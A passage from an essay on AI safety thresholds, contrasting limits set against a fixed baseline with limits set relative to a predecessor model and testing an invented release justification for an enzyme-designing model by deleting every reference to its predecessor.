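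They also point out that a developer can apply such a limit either to its best estimate of the increase or to the upper end of the confidence interval, and that choice can decide the result. The laboratory trial described earlier estimated that AI multiplied beginners' success by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the limit were a doubling, the models would pass on the best estimate and fail on the upper end. Raman and colleagues advise collecting more data when the interval includes the limit.

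Such a threshold counts as absolute if its baseline is fixed. A limit of "no more than double what people could achieve with the tools of 2023" stays the same however many models companies release. If existing attackers succeed 10 times a year with those tools, and the number of attackers does not change, the limit is 20 successes a year for every future model. A limit set relative to the latest model moves with each release, which allows the upward drift in risk described earlier. Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope". They are especially concerned about models that anyone can download, because developers cannot withdraw them if the limit proves too generous.

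The two kinds of standard are therefore less separate than premise 4 suggests. A comparison with a fixed baseline works like an absolute limit, and some absolute limits may have begun as comparisons. This does little to make a comparison useful when the predecessor lacked the capability. Uplift has the same problem when nobody could do the task with the older tools. Doubling zero still gives zero, so the developer again has to state how much it will tolerate.

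AI developers' absolute standards also fall short of those the argument calls for. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers mostly state levels of capability as proxies for levels of risk, and that these often leave out factors such as the number of attackers. If a comparative standard collapses, the absolute standard a developer falls back on may not yet specify a level of risk.

### Deleting the predecessor from a justification

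To test how much a developer's written safety argument depends on comparison, a reader can cross out every statement about the predecessor and every measurement that came from its use, then see which conclusions still follow. Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model would no longer follow. The model's "very low" rating would remain, but with less evidence behind it.

Here is a short invented justification for Model B, which can design new enzymes. Its predecessor, Model A, could not.

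1. In standard tests, Model B gives harmful advice no more often than Model A.
2. Specialists tried to get dangerous enzyme designs from Model B with its filter switched off. Of 40 attempts, two produced a design that worked.
3. Model B has the same filter as Model A, which last year missed 10 of the 1,000 dangerous biology requests that people sent to Model A.
4. We therefore expect one dangerous design to reach a user every two years. This is within our limit of one a year.
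5. This risk is smaller than others that people already accepted in Model A.
6. Model B is therefore safe enough to release.

The first statement is incomplete without Model A, because "no more often" then has no point of comparison. This need not be a fault. Harmful advice is a matched risk, and if someone properly established that Model A's rate was acceptable, comparing Model B with Model A is a sensible way to assess Model B. The deletion only shows that the reader needs to check for that earlier assessment.

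The second statement still holds in full, since the specialists tested Model B itself. Both figures in the third no longer apply. Model B still has a filter, but the reader no longer knows how often it fails or how many dangerous requests to expect.

This undermines the fourth statement, where the developer multiplied 10 missed requests by a 5% success rate to get half a design a year. The limit of one design a year still holds because it does not refer to Model A, but the estimate no longer holds. The fifth statement has to be dropped. If the fourth were sound, the developer would not need the fifth. If the developer had never set a limit of its own, the fifth would have been its only reason for calling the new risk acceptable, and the developer would have been relying on a borrowed level. Without the third and fifth statements, the sixth no longer follows.

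The developer can partly fix this with evidence about Model B. Suppose it sends 600 varied requests for dangerous enzyme designs through the filter, and the filter catches all of them. By the 3/t rule, with requests in place of years, the developer can be 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than 0.5% of requests like these. The specialists' two successes in 40 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%. Taking the pessimistic end of both ranges, the developer can expect to stay within its limit if it receives fewer than about 1,180 dangerous requests a year.

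That conclusion is more useful than the original one because the developer can act on it. The developer doesn't know how many requests Model B will attract, but it can count suspicious ones after release and restrict access if the number approaches 1,180. It could use last year's 1,000 requests to Model A as a first guess, but that is already close to 1,180, and a model that can design enzymes may well attract more people who want dangerous ones.

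The repair also shows that the original estimate treated the 5% success rate as exact, a weakness unrelated to Model A. At 17%, the 10 missed requests would have led to 1.7 dangerous designs a year, which is over the limit. Deletion alone would not have revealed this, because it removes evidence without checking what is left.

Deletion also doesn't show whether one dangerous design a year is a sensible limit, since a developer could pass the test with any number. To defend the limit, the developer has to consider how much harm one such design could do, who would suffer it, and how useful the skill is to everyone else. Comparison with Model A doesn't help with that, because Model A never produced a dangerous design.
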